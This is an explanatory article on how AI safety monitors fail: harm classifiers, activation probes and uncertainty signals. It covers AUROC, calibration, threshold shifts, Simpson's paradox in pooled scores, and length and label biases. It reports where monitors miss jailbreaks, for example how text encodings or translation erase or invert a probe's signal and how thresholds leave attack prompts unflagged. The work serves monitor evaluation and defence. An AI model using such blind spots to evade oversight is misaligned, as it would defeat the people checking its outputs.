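# Safety monitors whose validity changes or reverses across operating regimes

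## What a safety monitor measures, and what can change

A safety monitor is a score computed from an AI system's input, output or internal state, together with a rule that turns the score into an action, such as blocking a reply, logging a conversation for review, or passing a case to a slower, more expensive check. Companies that run large language models (the programs behind chatbots) use monitors because safety-trained models still answer some requests they should refuse. Evaluations often summarize a monitor's quality in a single number, but a monitor that does well on one kind of traffic can fail on another. In some documented cases the score reverses on the other traffic, so the dangerous cases look safest.

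### Three monitors

A text classifier for harmful requests is a second model that reads the user's message and returns a score for how harmful it looks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested four: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. It set a separate cut-off score for each classifier so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

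An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for every token (a word or a piece of one) as the model reads text. It doesn't need a second language model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers to recognise conversations in which the model's output could lead to serious harm. Their preferred probe takes an average over the tokens with learned weights, then converts the result z into a score between 0 and 1 using the function 1/(1 + e^−z). Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds only about a millionth of the computation that a comparable language-model monitor needs.

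Both kinds run in commercial products. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a text classifier. The system flags 0.05% of production traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has also added probes to its Gemini models.

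An uncertainty signal is used to detect error rather than harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put each question to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 20 times, took the most frequent answer, and averaged the confidence the model reported in the responses that gave that answer. Their simplest routing rule replaces the model's answer with a person's when this average falls below a set value. The monitor's score is thus the model's reported uncertainty, and the bad case is a wrong answer. Some of the questions asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, so a wrong answer could mean a missed deception.

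### From scores to error rates

Suppose a monitor scores ten requests and flags any that score above a threshold. The five harmful requests get 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags four of the five harmful requests, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would remove the false positive but miss one more harmful request.

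AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, leaves the threshold out. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it equals the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ that of a good one. The ten requests make 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful one scores higher in 22 of them, so AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Perfect ranking gives 1, coin-tossing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that bad cases tend to score lower than good ones.

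Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: among cases with a score of 0.7, about 70% should turn out to be bad. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the cases into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of bad cases, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the upper five requests average 0.76 and 80% of them are harmful; the lower five average 0.22 and 20% are harmful. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.02, and the ECE is 0.03. (Real evaluations use more bins and many more cases.)

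### Ranking, calibration and the threshold come apart

A monitor can have any one of these properties without the others. If it gives all ten requests a score of 0.5, its ECE falls to zero because half of them are harmful, but its AUROC drops to 0.5, so it can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Xu and colleagues found a similar case. On a general set of 191 questions, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.80. On 306 deception-detection items, the AUROC of every confidence measure they tried fell to about 0.50. Recalibrating one measure on those items cut its ECE from 0.255 to 0.052, but its AUROC stayed at 0.514. The recalibrated confidence roughly matched how often the model was right on such items overall, but using it to choose which answers a person should review would be about as good as choosing at random.

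A monitor with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all false positive rates and most operators can tolerate only low ones. The preferred probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe found 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor found 55%. Detection can also drop abruptly when the threshold is tightened slightly. In *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), a detector that reads the internal state of Llama-2 ranked one family of attack prompts above harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.942. It flagged all of that family at a false positive rate of 7.6% but only 11% at 5.4%, because most of the family's scores sat in a narrow band just under the stricter threshold.

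*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an even starker contrast for an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. The threshold produced no false alarms on the test data, so it may have been set too high. The AUROC is also based on single attempts and the detection figure on whole tasks, a difference that matters a good deal for long-running agents.

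### Valid for what, and on whom

All these numbers depend on what counts as a bad case, and changing that definition can overturn the result even if the scores stay the same. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, scored disguised requests to Llama-3.1-8B using the model's internal attention patterns. The score detected harmful intent with an AUROC of 0.803. They then took the 100 harmful requests alone and tested how well the score identified those that drew a harmful reply. The AUROC was 0.220, because the 27 requests that succeeded mostly scored below the 73 that failed. Automated judges decided what counted as success, and a second judge accepted only 14 of the 27, but the AUROC under its labels was also 0.220.

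Karne found a milder form of the same problem in text classifiers. At a fixed 1% false positive rate, all four classifiers flagged a larger share of the harmful requests that the protected model refused than of those it answered. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 6.4. A benchmark that counts all harmful requests equally gives full credit for flagging requests the model refused, although those flags prevented no harm.

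*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) points out that an AUROC ranking of two monitors is specific to one mix of tasks or users, and that changing only the proportions can reverse it. Gao proposes tying each claim about a monitor to eight declared fields, including the target, the unit on which an alarm counts and the population used to set the threshold. If one field changes, the claim needs new evidence or an argument that the old evidence still applies.

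An operating regime is a set of cases that share a condition under which the monitor runs, such as medical questions, prompts longer than 10,000 tokens, or answers the model gives with more than 90% confidence. Regimes can overlap, and the ones an evaluator thinks of may not be the ones that matter. Whether the operator can recognise the regime before acting also matters for repairs. The operator can measure length directly from the input, but identifying the topic usually takes another classifier, which makes its own errors. Nobody can be certain whether the model will comply with a request until it has replied.

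### Shifted, lost and reversed

When a monitor moves into a new regime, three different things can happen to it. The table applies each to the ten requests above, keeping the threshold at 0.5.

| New regime | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUROC | TPR | FPR | ECE | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.88 | 80% | 20% | 0.03 | none needed |
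| Scores shift (each moves halfway to 1) | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 0.245 | threshold of 0.75 |
| Ranking lost | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 40% | 60% | 0.37 | a different signal |
| Ranking reversed (each score s becomes 1 − s) | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.12 | 20% | 80% | 0.57 | knowing the sign |

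**Shifted scores.** The monitor still scores harmful requests above harmless ones, but its threshold is in the wrong place. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of a linear probe to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset, the same threshold flagged between 12% and 20%, depending on which of four models the probe was applied to. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought false alarms back to roughly 3–5%, but it also cut the average detection rate across twelve attack families from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The higher detection rates had depended on a threshold that flagged more than the intended 5% of real users' harmless prompts.

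Shifts in practice are rarely as simple as the one in the table. On one collection of harder prompts, the AUROC of Luo and colleagues' score fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.925 to 0.559 at the old threshold. Changing only the threshold raised F1 to 0.664, and the best possible threshold would have given 0.678. Part of the remaining gap comes from the different share of harmful prompts in the new collection, and part comes from worse ranking.

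**Lost ranking.** Luo and colleagues also passed all their harmful and harmless prompts through simple text encodings, and AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold flags about the same share of harmless prompts as harmful ones. The operator needs a different signal, which could be a new classifier trained on the same activations with better-chosen labels.

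**Reversed ranking.** A score that ranks cases in reverse still carries information, and subtracting the score from 1 recovers all of it. An AUROC of 0.12, for example, becomes 0.88. When Luo and colleagues machine-translated their prompts into Japanese, their score's AUROC was 0.228. Flipping the score gives 0.772, close to the 0.802 and 0.778 they measured in Chinese and French. They trace the inversion to an artefact of the translation, so the result illustrates an inverted score but is weak evidence about real Japanese users.

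### Why rescaling repairs only the shift

When a score becomes unreliable, a natural response is to recalibrate it by passing it through a function g fitted on fresh data. If g is strictly increasing, then g(s) > g(t) exactly when s > t, so all 25 comparisons in the example come out as before and AUROC doesn't change. An AUROC of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and one of 0.12 stays at 0.12. Any threshold on the rescaled score flags exactly the same cases as some threshold on the original score, so rescaling adds no new combinations of TPR and FPR. It can still put a fixed threshold back in a sensible place and make the scores readable as probabilities.

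Recalibration is guaranteed to preserve AUROC only if it applies the same strictly increasing function to every case. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, fits a step function, which merges neighbouring scores into ties and can change AUROC slightly. In Xu and colleagues' results, it went from 0.804 to 0.809. Movahhedrad and colleagues note that using a separate increasing function for each group can change the AUROC of the groups taken together, although the AUROC within each group stays the same. A better pooled AUROC after recalibrating each regime separately is therefore not evidence that the monitor ranks cases better within any regime.

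Flipping a score's sign repairs a reversal, but only for someone who knows where the reversal holds. The score that had an AUROC of 0.220 for picking out successful requests from among harmful ones would reach 0.780 if flipped. Applied to all traffic, however, the flipped score would have an AUROC of 0.197 for harmful intent and would flag mostly harmless prompts. Luo and colleagues used the same internal features to train a new classifier on actual outcomes, and it reached 0.930 at picking out the successful harmful requests.

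Sometimes the sign of a monitor's signal cannot be known in advance. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) fitted anomaly detectors to nine of the ten categories in a standard image collection and measured how well they picked out the tenth, repeating this for each category. When the detectors worked from raw pixels, an average of 43% of the results across three detection methods fell below 0.5. An operator who does not know which kind of anomaly will turn up has no basis for choosing whether to treat high or low scores as anomalous. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in agents, where the direction of an uncertainty signal changes from one environment to another.

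A single AUROC below 0.5 may also be due to chance, as Ascárate and colleagues warn. If a score is unrelated to the outcome and there are no ties, the standard error of AUROC with m bad and n good cases is √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). With five bad and five good cases, the standard error is 0.19, so an AUROC of 0.3 would be only about one standard error below 0.5. With 27 bad and 73 good cases, it is 0.065, so an AUROC of 0.220 is more than four standard errors below 0.5.

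An AUROC near 0.5 can also be misleading. Pooling the ten unchanged requests in the table with the ten reversed ones gives an AUROC of exactly 0.50. This is related to Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups hides or reverses a relation that holds within them. An operator who saw only the pooled figure would discard a signal that works in both regimes if its sign is set correctly for each.

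## How pooled scores can hide or invent a monitor's skill

Pooling scores across regimes can hide a signal that works, or make a monitor appear skilled when it has no skill in any single regime. Both errors come from a fact about averages that statisticians have known since around 1900.

### Simpson's paradox

In 1951 the statistician Edward Simpson published an invented medical example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces. Treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among both men and women, but not overall. Among men, 62% of treated patients recovered (8 of 13), compared with 57% of untreated ones (4 of 7). Among women, the rates were 44% (12 of 27) and 40% (2 of 5). When the sexes are pooled, half of the treated patients (20 of 40) and half of the untreated ones (6 of 12) recovered, so the treatment seems to do nothing.

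Men recovered more often than women, treated or not. Most of the treated patients were women (27 of 40), while most of the untreated ones were men (7 of 12). This imbalance lowers the treated group's overall recovery rate by just enough to cancel the treatment's benefit. With other numbers, it can outweigh the benefit and make the treatment look harmful in the pooled data.

If treatment and recovery are positively associated in the pooled data but unrelated or negatively associated in each of two subgroups, then membership of one subgroup must be associated with both treatment and recovery, according to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. No reversal can occur if both subgroups are equally likely to get the treatment. In a simpler case, named after the statistician George Udny Yule, two things that are unrelated in every subgroup become related when the subgroups are pooled.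 For example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache, but the two are unrelated among people who drank the same amount the night before.

For a monitor, the flag corresponds to the treatment, an error to recovery, and the regime to sex. The encyclopedia cites simulations in which full reversals occurred in at most about 3% of random tables. But monitor data aren't random. Many scores rise when the input is hard or unusual, and models make more errors on such inputs, so the regime is often linked to both the flag and the errors, as the paradox requires.

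### A flag that looks useful only when pooled

Suppose a monitor flags answers as likely errors, and its traffic is split evenly between an easy regime and a hard one. The counts below are invented and represent exact rates, with no sampling error.

| Regime | Flagged | Errors among flagged | Unflagged | Errors among unflagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 36 (4%) | 0.475 |
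| Hard | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0.481 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 362 (36.2%) | 1,000 | 86 (8.6%) | 0.698 |

Flagged answers are safer than unflagged ones in both the easy and hard regimes. When the two regimes are pooled, however, flagged answers look four times as dangerous as unflagged ones. This happens because the monitor flags 90% of hard cases and only 10% of easy ones, and hard cases go wrong far more often. In the pooled data, the flag mostly indicates which regime a case came from.

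The AUROC column follows from the counts. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUROC formula reduces to

AUROC = ½ (1 + TPR − FPR).

In the easy regime, the monitor flags 2 of 38 errors (5.3%) and 98 of 962 correct answers (10.2%), which gives an AUROC of 0.475. In the hard regime, it flags 360 of 410 errors and 540 of 590 correct answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.481. In the pooled data, it flags 362 of 448 errors and 638 of 1,552 correct answers, and the AUROC rises to 0.698.

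The monitor's pooled skill is of real use to a reviewer with time for 1,000 cases. Reading the flagged cases will find 362 of the 448 errors, or 81%, while a random selection would find half. But a reviewer who ignored the monitor and read all the hard cases would find 410 errors, or 92%, for the same work. This rule has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in each regime, because it treats all cases in a regime alike, but 0.768 in the pooled data, which is Yule's version of the paradox. If the operator can already tell the regimes apart, the monitor's pooled AUROC of 0.698 should therefore be compared with 0.768, not 0.5.

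Pooling can also lead a developer to choose the wrong sign. Flipping the flag would raise its AUROC slightly within each regime, to 0.525 in the easy one and 0.519 in the hard one, but would lower the pooled AUROC from 0.698 to 0.302. A developer who tuned the monitor on pooled AUROC would therefore keep the unflipped version, which is worse in both regimes.

The reversal disappears if the monitor flags the same share of cases in each regime. If it flagged 500 cases in each and the four error rates stayed the same, 21% of flagged answers and 27% of unflagged ones would be errors. The pooled AUROC would be 0.459, below 0.5 as it is in each regime separately.

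### Which pairs a pooled AUROC compares

The general formula comes straight from the definition of AUROC. Draw one bad case and one good case at random from the pooled data. Let a_g be the share of all bad cases that belong to regime g, and b_h the share of all good cases that belong to regime h. The two draws are independent, so the bad case comes from g and the good case from h with probability a_g b_h. Let A_gh be the AUROC for bad cases from g against good cases from h. Adding up over all pairs of regimes gives

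AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h a_g b_h A_gh.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on bias in clinical prediction, gives this formula for two groups of patients and credits the cross-group terms to Kallus and Zhou. Terms with g = h measure ranking within a regime, while the others compare a bad case in one regime with a good case in another.

The example has 448 errors and 1,552 correct answers, which make 695,296 pairs.

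| Error from | Correct answer from | Pairs | Weight | AUROC on these pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 36,556 | 5.3% | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Hard | Hard | 241,900 | 34.8% | 0.481 | 0.167 |
| Hard | Easy | 394,420 | 56.7% | 0.888 | 0.504 |
| Easy | Hard | 22,420 | 3.2% | 0.069 | 0.002 |

About 60% of the pairs cross regimes, and nearly all of those match an error on a hard case with a correct answer on an easy one. The monitor gets most of these right simply because it flags most hard cases. These pairs contribute 0.504 of the 0.698 total.

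With the same weights, pooling can hide a good monitor's skill. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.88 in each regime, but every score in the hard regime is lower than every score in the easy one, perhaps because the hard inputs come in a different format. The monitor then misranks every pair that combines an error from the hard regime with a correct output from the easy one, and its pooled AUROC is 0.385. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) splits AUROC into parts within and between clusters because inconsistent scores between clusters can lower the overall AUROC even when the ranking inside each cluster is good.

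The weights also depend on how much traffic each regime gets. If hard cases made up 1% of the example's traffic instead of half, the same flag with the same error rates would have a pooled AUROC of 0.513. Movahhedrad and colleagues point out that when a regime gets more traffic, its shares of the bad cases and of the good cases both grow, at rates that depend on how often errors occur there. An evaluator therefore can't predict the effect on pooled AUROC by adjusting one weight at a time.

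The cross-regime terms also explain why one monitor can outscore another in every regime but score lower after pooling. The flipped flag outscores the rule "flag everything hard" in both the easy regime (0.525 against 0.5) and the hard regime (0.519 against 0.5), but its pooled score is 0.302, against 0.768 for the rule.

Pooled AUROC is still meaningful, but Movahhedrad and colleagues tie the choice of metric to how the operator uses the scores. If a single ranked list of cases from all regimes decides which ones a reviewer sees, comparisons across regimes matter, and pooled AUROC includes them. If the operator ranks cases only within each task, an average of the per-task AUROCs is the better measure because it leaves out comparisons between tasks, which the operator won't make.

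### Four sets of questions and two rankings

The same happens with real monitors. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tests ways of predicting whether an omni-modal model, one that accepts text, images, audio and video, has answered correctly. Its benchmark, UNO-Bench, has 3,730 questions in four splits: 1,000 with audio, 1,480 with visual material, 1,000 multiple-choice questions combining both, and 250 open-ended questions combining both.

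Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 each answered every question six times. Another model grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and the largest group supplied the final answer. Each method then attached a confidence to that answer:

- Self-consistency is the share of the six answers that agree with the final one.
- Semantic volume and radial dispersion measure how far apart the six answers lie as embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent meaning.
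- Self-probing asks the model how likely its answer is to be right.
- UMPIRE combines several answers with a model's internal states.
- Average grounding weights each answer's vote by how close its written reasoning lies to the question's images or audio, again as embeddings. The combined chain score chooses among several such measures of the reasoning, using labelled examples.

| Answers from | Method | Pooled AUROC | Average over four splits |
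|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Semantic volume | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Gemini | Radial dispersion | 0.636 | 0.604 |
| Gemini | Average grounding | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| Gemini | Combined chain score | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| Gemini | Self-consistency | 0.599 | 0.593 |
| MiniCPM | Self-probing | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| MiniCPM | UMPIRE | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| MiniCPM | Semantic volume | 0.654 | 0.588 |
| MiniCPM | Combined chain score | 0.650 | 0.660 |
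| MiniCPM | Self-consistency | 0.638 | 0.656 |

On Gemini's answers, semantic volume has the best pooled score, but average grounding does better when scores are computed within each split and then averaged. On MiniCPM's answers, self-probing is clearly first on the pooled score but only level with self-consistency on the per-split average. Ghinassi and colleagues therefore use the per-split average as their main summary. The models answered about 40% of the questions correctly on the hardest split and more than 80% on the easiest, so most pairs of a right and a wrong answer come from different splits. Any method that gives higher confidence on the easier splits ranks many of those pairs correctly, even if it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within a split.

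Their results for MiniCPM include a complete Simpson reversal. Semantic volume loses to self-consistency on every split and wins after pooling:

| MiniCPM's answers | Self-consistency | Semantic volume |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.724 | 0.717 |
| Combined, multiple choice | 0.546 | 0.514 |
| Combined, open-ended | 0.678 | 0.514 |
| Visual | 0.676 | 0.609 |
| Pooled | 0.638 | 0.654 |

A significance test does not protect against this. In a pooled comparison on the same questions, self-probing beat the reasoning-based scores by 0.039 with a p-value of 0.003, but the two are about level when each split is scored separately and the results are averaged. Ghinassi and colleagues defend their pooled comparisons by arguing that the part of the result that comes from differences between splits is common to both methods and largely cancels. It cancels only if both methods' scores follow the difficulty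 of the splits to the same extent, and here self-probing evidently followed it more closely. The low p-value shows that the pooled difference would probably recur on a new sample with the same mix of questions, not that self-probing is better at spotting wrong answers on any one kind of question.

The average also has weaknesses. It gives 250 open-ended questions the same weight as 1,480 visual ones, and its margins are small. Average grounding leads semantic volume by less than 0.01, while the question-level confidence intervals, available only for the pooled results, are about 0.04 wide. The evidence that semantic volume loses its lead is stronger than the evidence for the new order. An average can also hide a failure as easily as a pooled score can. Self-consistency averages 0.593 with Gemini but scores 0.451 on audio, where greater agreement among the answers was associated with error.

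Separating the declared splits may not be enough either, since cases within a split still differ in ways that affect both the score and the outcome. When Ghinassi and colleagues compared only questions with the same share of agreement among the six answers, the AUROC of average grounding on Gemini's visual questions fell from 0.732 to 0.575. Most of its apparent contribution came from the vote share, which self-consistency already provides. The method is therefore largely redundant there, but not wrong, because agreement is a legitimate sign of a correct answer on those questions. Answer length is a bigger problem because it can affect the labels as well as the scores.

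### Length in the score and in the label

An evaluator who tests an uncertainty score needs to know which answers are wrong. Human graders are expensive, so a program called a correctness function usually compares each answer with a reference answer. A common one, ROUGE-L F1, combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that appears in the reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the first share is 100% but the second is only one word in six, so the F1 score is 0.29. Under the usual threshold of 0.5, this correct answer counts as an error.

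The monitor might use sequence probability, the probability the model assigned to the whole answer. Each extra token multiplies this probability by a number below 1, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. The monitor then flags the long answer, the correctness function marks it wrong, and the evaluation records a hit.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such a shared bias skews AUROC, and contrast it with labelling errors that have nothing to do with the score. Independent errors do less harm. If a fraction a of the cases labelled bad are really good, a fraction b of those labelled good are really bad, and the mistakes are unrelated to the score among cases of the same true kind, then

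measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong (a = b = 0.1), a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every monitor's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the monitors keep the same order as long as fewer than half the labels in each group are wrong.

Correlated errors offer no such guarantee. If half of all answers are long and the model is right 70% of the time on both long and short answers, length is unrelated to correctness, and a monitor that flags every long answer has a true AUROC of 0.5. But if the correctness function wrongly rejects one in five of the long correct answers, the measured error rate is 44% for long answers and 30% for short ones, and the monitor's measured AUROC is 0.575. Like sex in Simpson's example, length is linked to both the flag and the outcome, but here the link to the outcome exists only in the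 labels.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness functions, on four question-answering datasets and four models. Changing only the correctness function changed the ranking of the methods. Two crude baselines, the number of tokens and the number of characters in the answer, gave the clearest sign of a shared bias. They were competitive when the correctness function compared words or embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

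To find out which ranking was right, the researchers also had four annotators judge each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed best with the annotators, and most of the word-based and embedding-based functions agreed poorly. Some of these functions showed no agreement at all, because a badly chosen threshold gave nearly every answer the same label. The length effect also appeared in the answers that all the annotators graded alike. ROUGE-L F1 favoured short responses, while AlignScore, which uses a language model trained for such comparisons, separated right from wrong answers at any length.

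Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges, after checking their grades against human grades on each new task. These judges can also share biases with a monitor. If the same model rates its confidence in its answers and later grades them, its grading errors may well correlate with those ratings. The experiments by Santilli and colleagues cover only questions with a single short answer, where correctness is easier to define than in a summary or a long report.

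### Two scores with opposite length trends

Averaging over tokens is an obvious way to correct for the length effect in sequence probability. For an answer of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, sequence probability gives an uncertainty of −Σ log pᵢ, which adds a term for every token. Perplexity divides that sum by L before taking the exponential, so in principle long and short answers should be comparable.

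Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that averaging over tokens tends to replace one trend between uncertainty and length with the opposite one. They plotted uncertainty against length for eight translation datasets, one of school mathematics problems and one of news summaries, with 2,000 examples from each. On German-to-English translations by Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.445 for sequence probability and −0.076 for perplexity, on normalised scales. A monitor built on sequence probability would therefore flag too many long translations, and one built on perplexity would flag too many short ones, although both use the same token probabilities.

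Whether a length trend is an error depends on the task. On most of the translation datasets, automatic measures of quality barely changed with length, so nearly all of the trend in the uncertainty scores was spurious. On the mathematics problems, accuracy did fall as answers grew longer, because hard problems need more steps. Longer summaries scored slightly better.

The correction has two forms. Where quality doesn't depend on length, the method fits a straight line û = α·length + β to the uncertainty scores of a set of unlabelled outputs, and then subtracts it:

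corrected uncertainty = u − û.

Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty of 10 for a 20-token answer and 20 for a 40-token one. A 40-token answer with an uncertainty of 18 gets a corrected score of −2, and a 20-token answer with an uncertainty of 12 gets +2. The short answer now ranks as more uncertain, although its raw score is lower. Because the amount subtracted varies with length, this correction can change AUROC, while ordinary recalibration with one increasing function can't.

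When quality does depend on length, removing the whole trend would discard useful information. The method then uses labelled examples to fit a second line, q̂, to quality against length, and computes u − û − q̂ to restore the useful part of the trend.

Vashurin and colleagues measured the correction's benefit with the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks how much the quality of the remaining outputs rises as the most uncertain ones are discarded. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. On translation, the correction raised the ratio for sequence probability by 0.09 on average under two quality measures and by 0.18 under a third. For perplexity, the gains were 0.02 to 0.05. A method based on the similarity of several sampled answers had little length trend before the correction and gained almost nothing from it.

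The pattern switched on the mathematics problems, where perplexity gained 0.09 and sequence probability gained nothing. This fits the trends, because sequence probability already correctly rated long solutions as riskier, while perplexity rated them as safer. However, the correction is a straight line, and Vashurin and colleagues warn that it may poorly fit dialogue or multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall in phases. The correction's second form also needs labelled examples, and any length bias in those labels would carry over into the corrected score.

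### Reasoning length as a signal

Reasoning models write out a long working, called a trace, before they answer, and the length of that trace can also serve as a monitor. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) predicted errors from trace length alone, treating longer traces as less certain. They tested four models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion on ten datasets. Averaged over datasets and prompts, the AUROC for trace length was within two or three points (on a scale of 100) of the AUROC for the confidence that the models stated in words. For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC for trace length averaged 0.728 and ranged from 0.616 to 0.810 across the datasets.

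Putting the two signals on a common scale and adding them worked better than using either one alone in 110 of 120 combinations of large model, dataset and prompt. Trace length carried little information about errors in the base models and became useful only after they were trained for reasoning.

Difficulty is the obvious hidden variable, because hard questions need longer traces and draw more errors. Trace length might therefore only sort questions by difficulty, just as the flag in the worked example sorted cases by regime. Devic and colleagues checked this on 10,000 mathematics questions with difficulty ratings. The traces of correct answers grew longer with difficulty, so part of the AUROC on mixed questions comes from comparisons between difficulty levels. But trace length still separated right from wrong answers better than chance within each level. Another language model, GPT-4o, assigned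 the ratings, and questions with the same rating can still differ in difficulty, so the check reduces the confounding but doesn't remove it.

A second possible explanation is the training method. The reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, which weakens the penalty for long wrong answers. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that removes the division. Average AUROC for trace length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with the variant, so the division cannot be the main cause. But the gains are small, and on one of the ten datasets trace length stayed near or below chance throughout.

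The researchers favour another explanation, that longer traces contain more "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" where the model's next-token probabilities are spread over many options. Counting the 50 most uncertain tokens gave OpenThinker2 an average AUROC of 0.738, slightly above that of trace length. Counting only the best single word, usually "maybe", gave 0.724, but this figure is inflated because the researchers chose the word for each dataset by its AUROC on that same dataset.

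These findings are compatible with the warning from Santilli and colleagues. If the grader looks only at the final answer, the length of the trace cannot bias the label directly, so the relation between length and error reflects the model's behavior rather than the grading. That relation may still not generalize, because all the models come from one family, Qwen2.5, and trace length became less informative on the hardest questions, where the models were often wrong.

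### When the wording gives away the label

Some benchmarks contain a stronger clue than length. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the model's sources don't support, and many detectors are said to find it in the model's internal state. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six question sets with Llama-3.3-70B and repeated part of the work on eleven other models. In four of the sets, the prompt contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one. In the other two, the model writes its own answer, which is labelled afterwards.

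As a control, they built a score that only compares the words of the hallucinated answers with those of the reference answers, without using the model. On HaluEval, a widely used collection of the first kind, this control reached an AUROC of 0.98. Two methods that read Llama's activations reached 1.00, and the researchers' own activation probe, DRIFT, reached 0.96. The control also scored 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

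A match with the control doesn't prove that a detector relies on wording, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways, and the control needs the reference answer, which a monitor in use would not have. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got better evidence when they reran DRIFT on HaluEval questions with answers that the model had generated freely, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Pooling supplied and generated answers would have mixed a regime in which the label leaks into the text with one in which it doesn't.

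Several published detectors, including INSIDE, MIND and HaloScope, did not benefit from the leak. They scored close to 0.5 on HaluEval even with the clue available, because they lacked signal from the start.

Two activation probes did better on HaluBench, where the model writes its own answers. DRIFT reached 0.915 and SAPLMA, a simpler probe from 2023, reached 0.911. It is unclear how much of this is real detection. The text control scored 0.77 in the main HaluBench results, although a summary chart in *PARALLAX* shows about 0.50. An automated judge supplied the HaluBench labels, so a bias shared by the judge and the probes could have raised the scores. On RAGTruth, where human experts labelled the model's answers, both probes scored below 0.5 and nearly every other method fell between 0.43 and 0.57.

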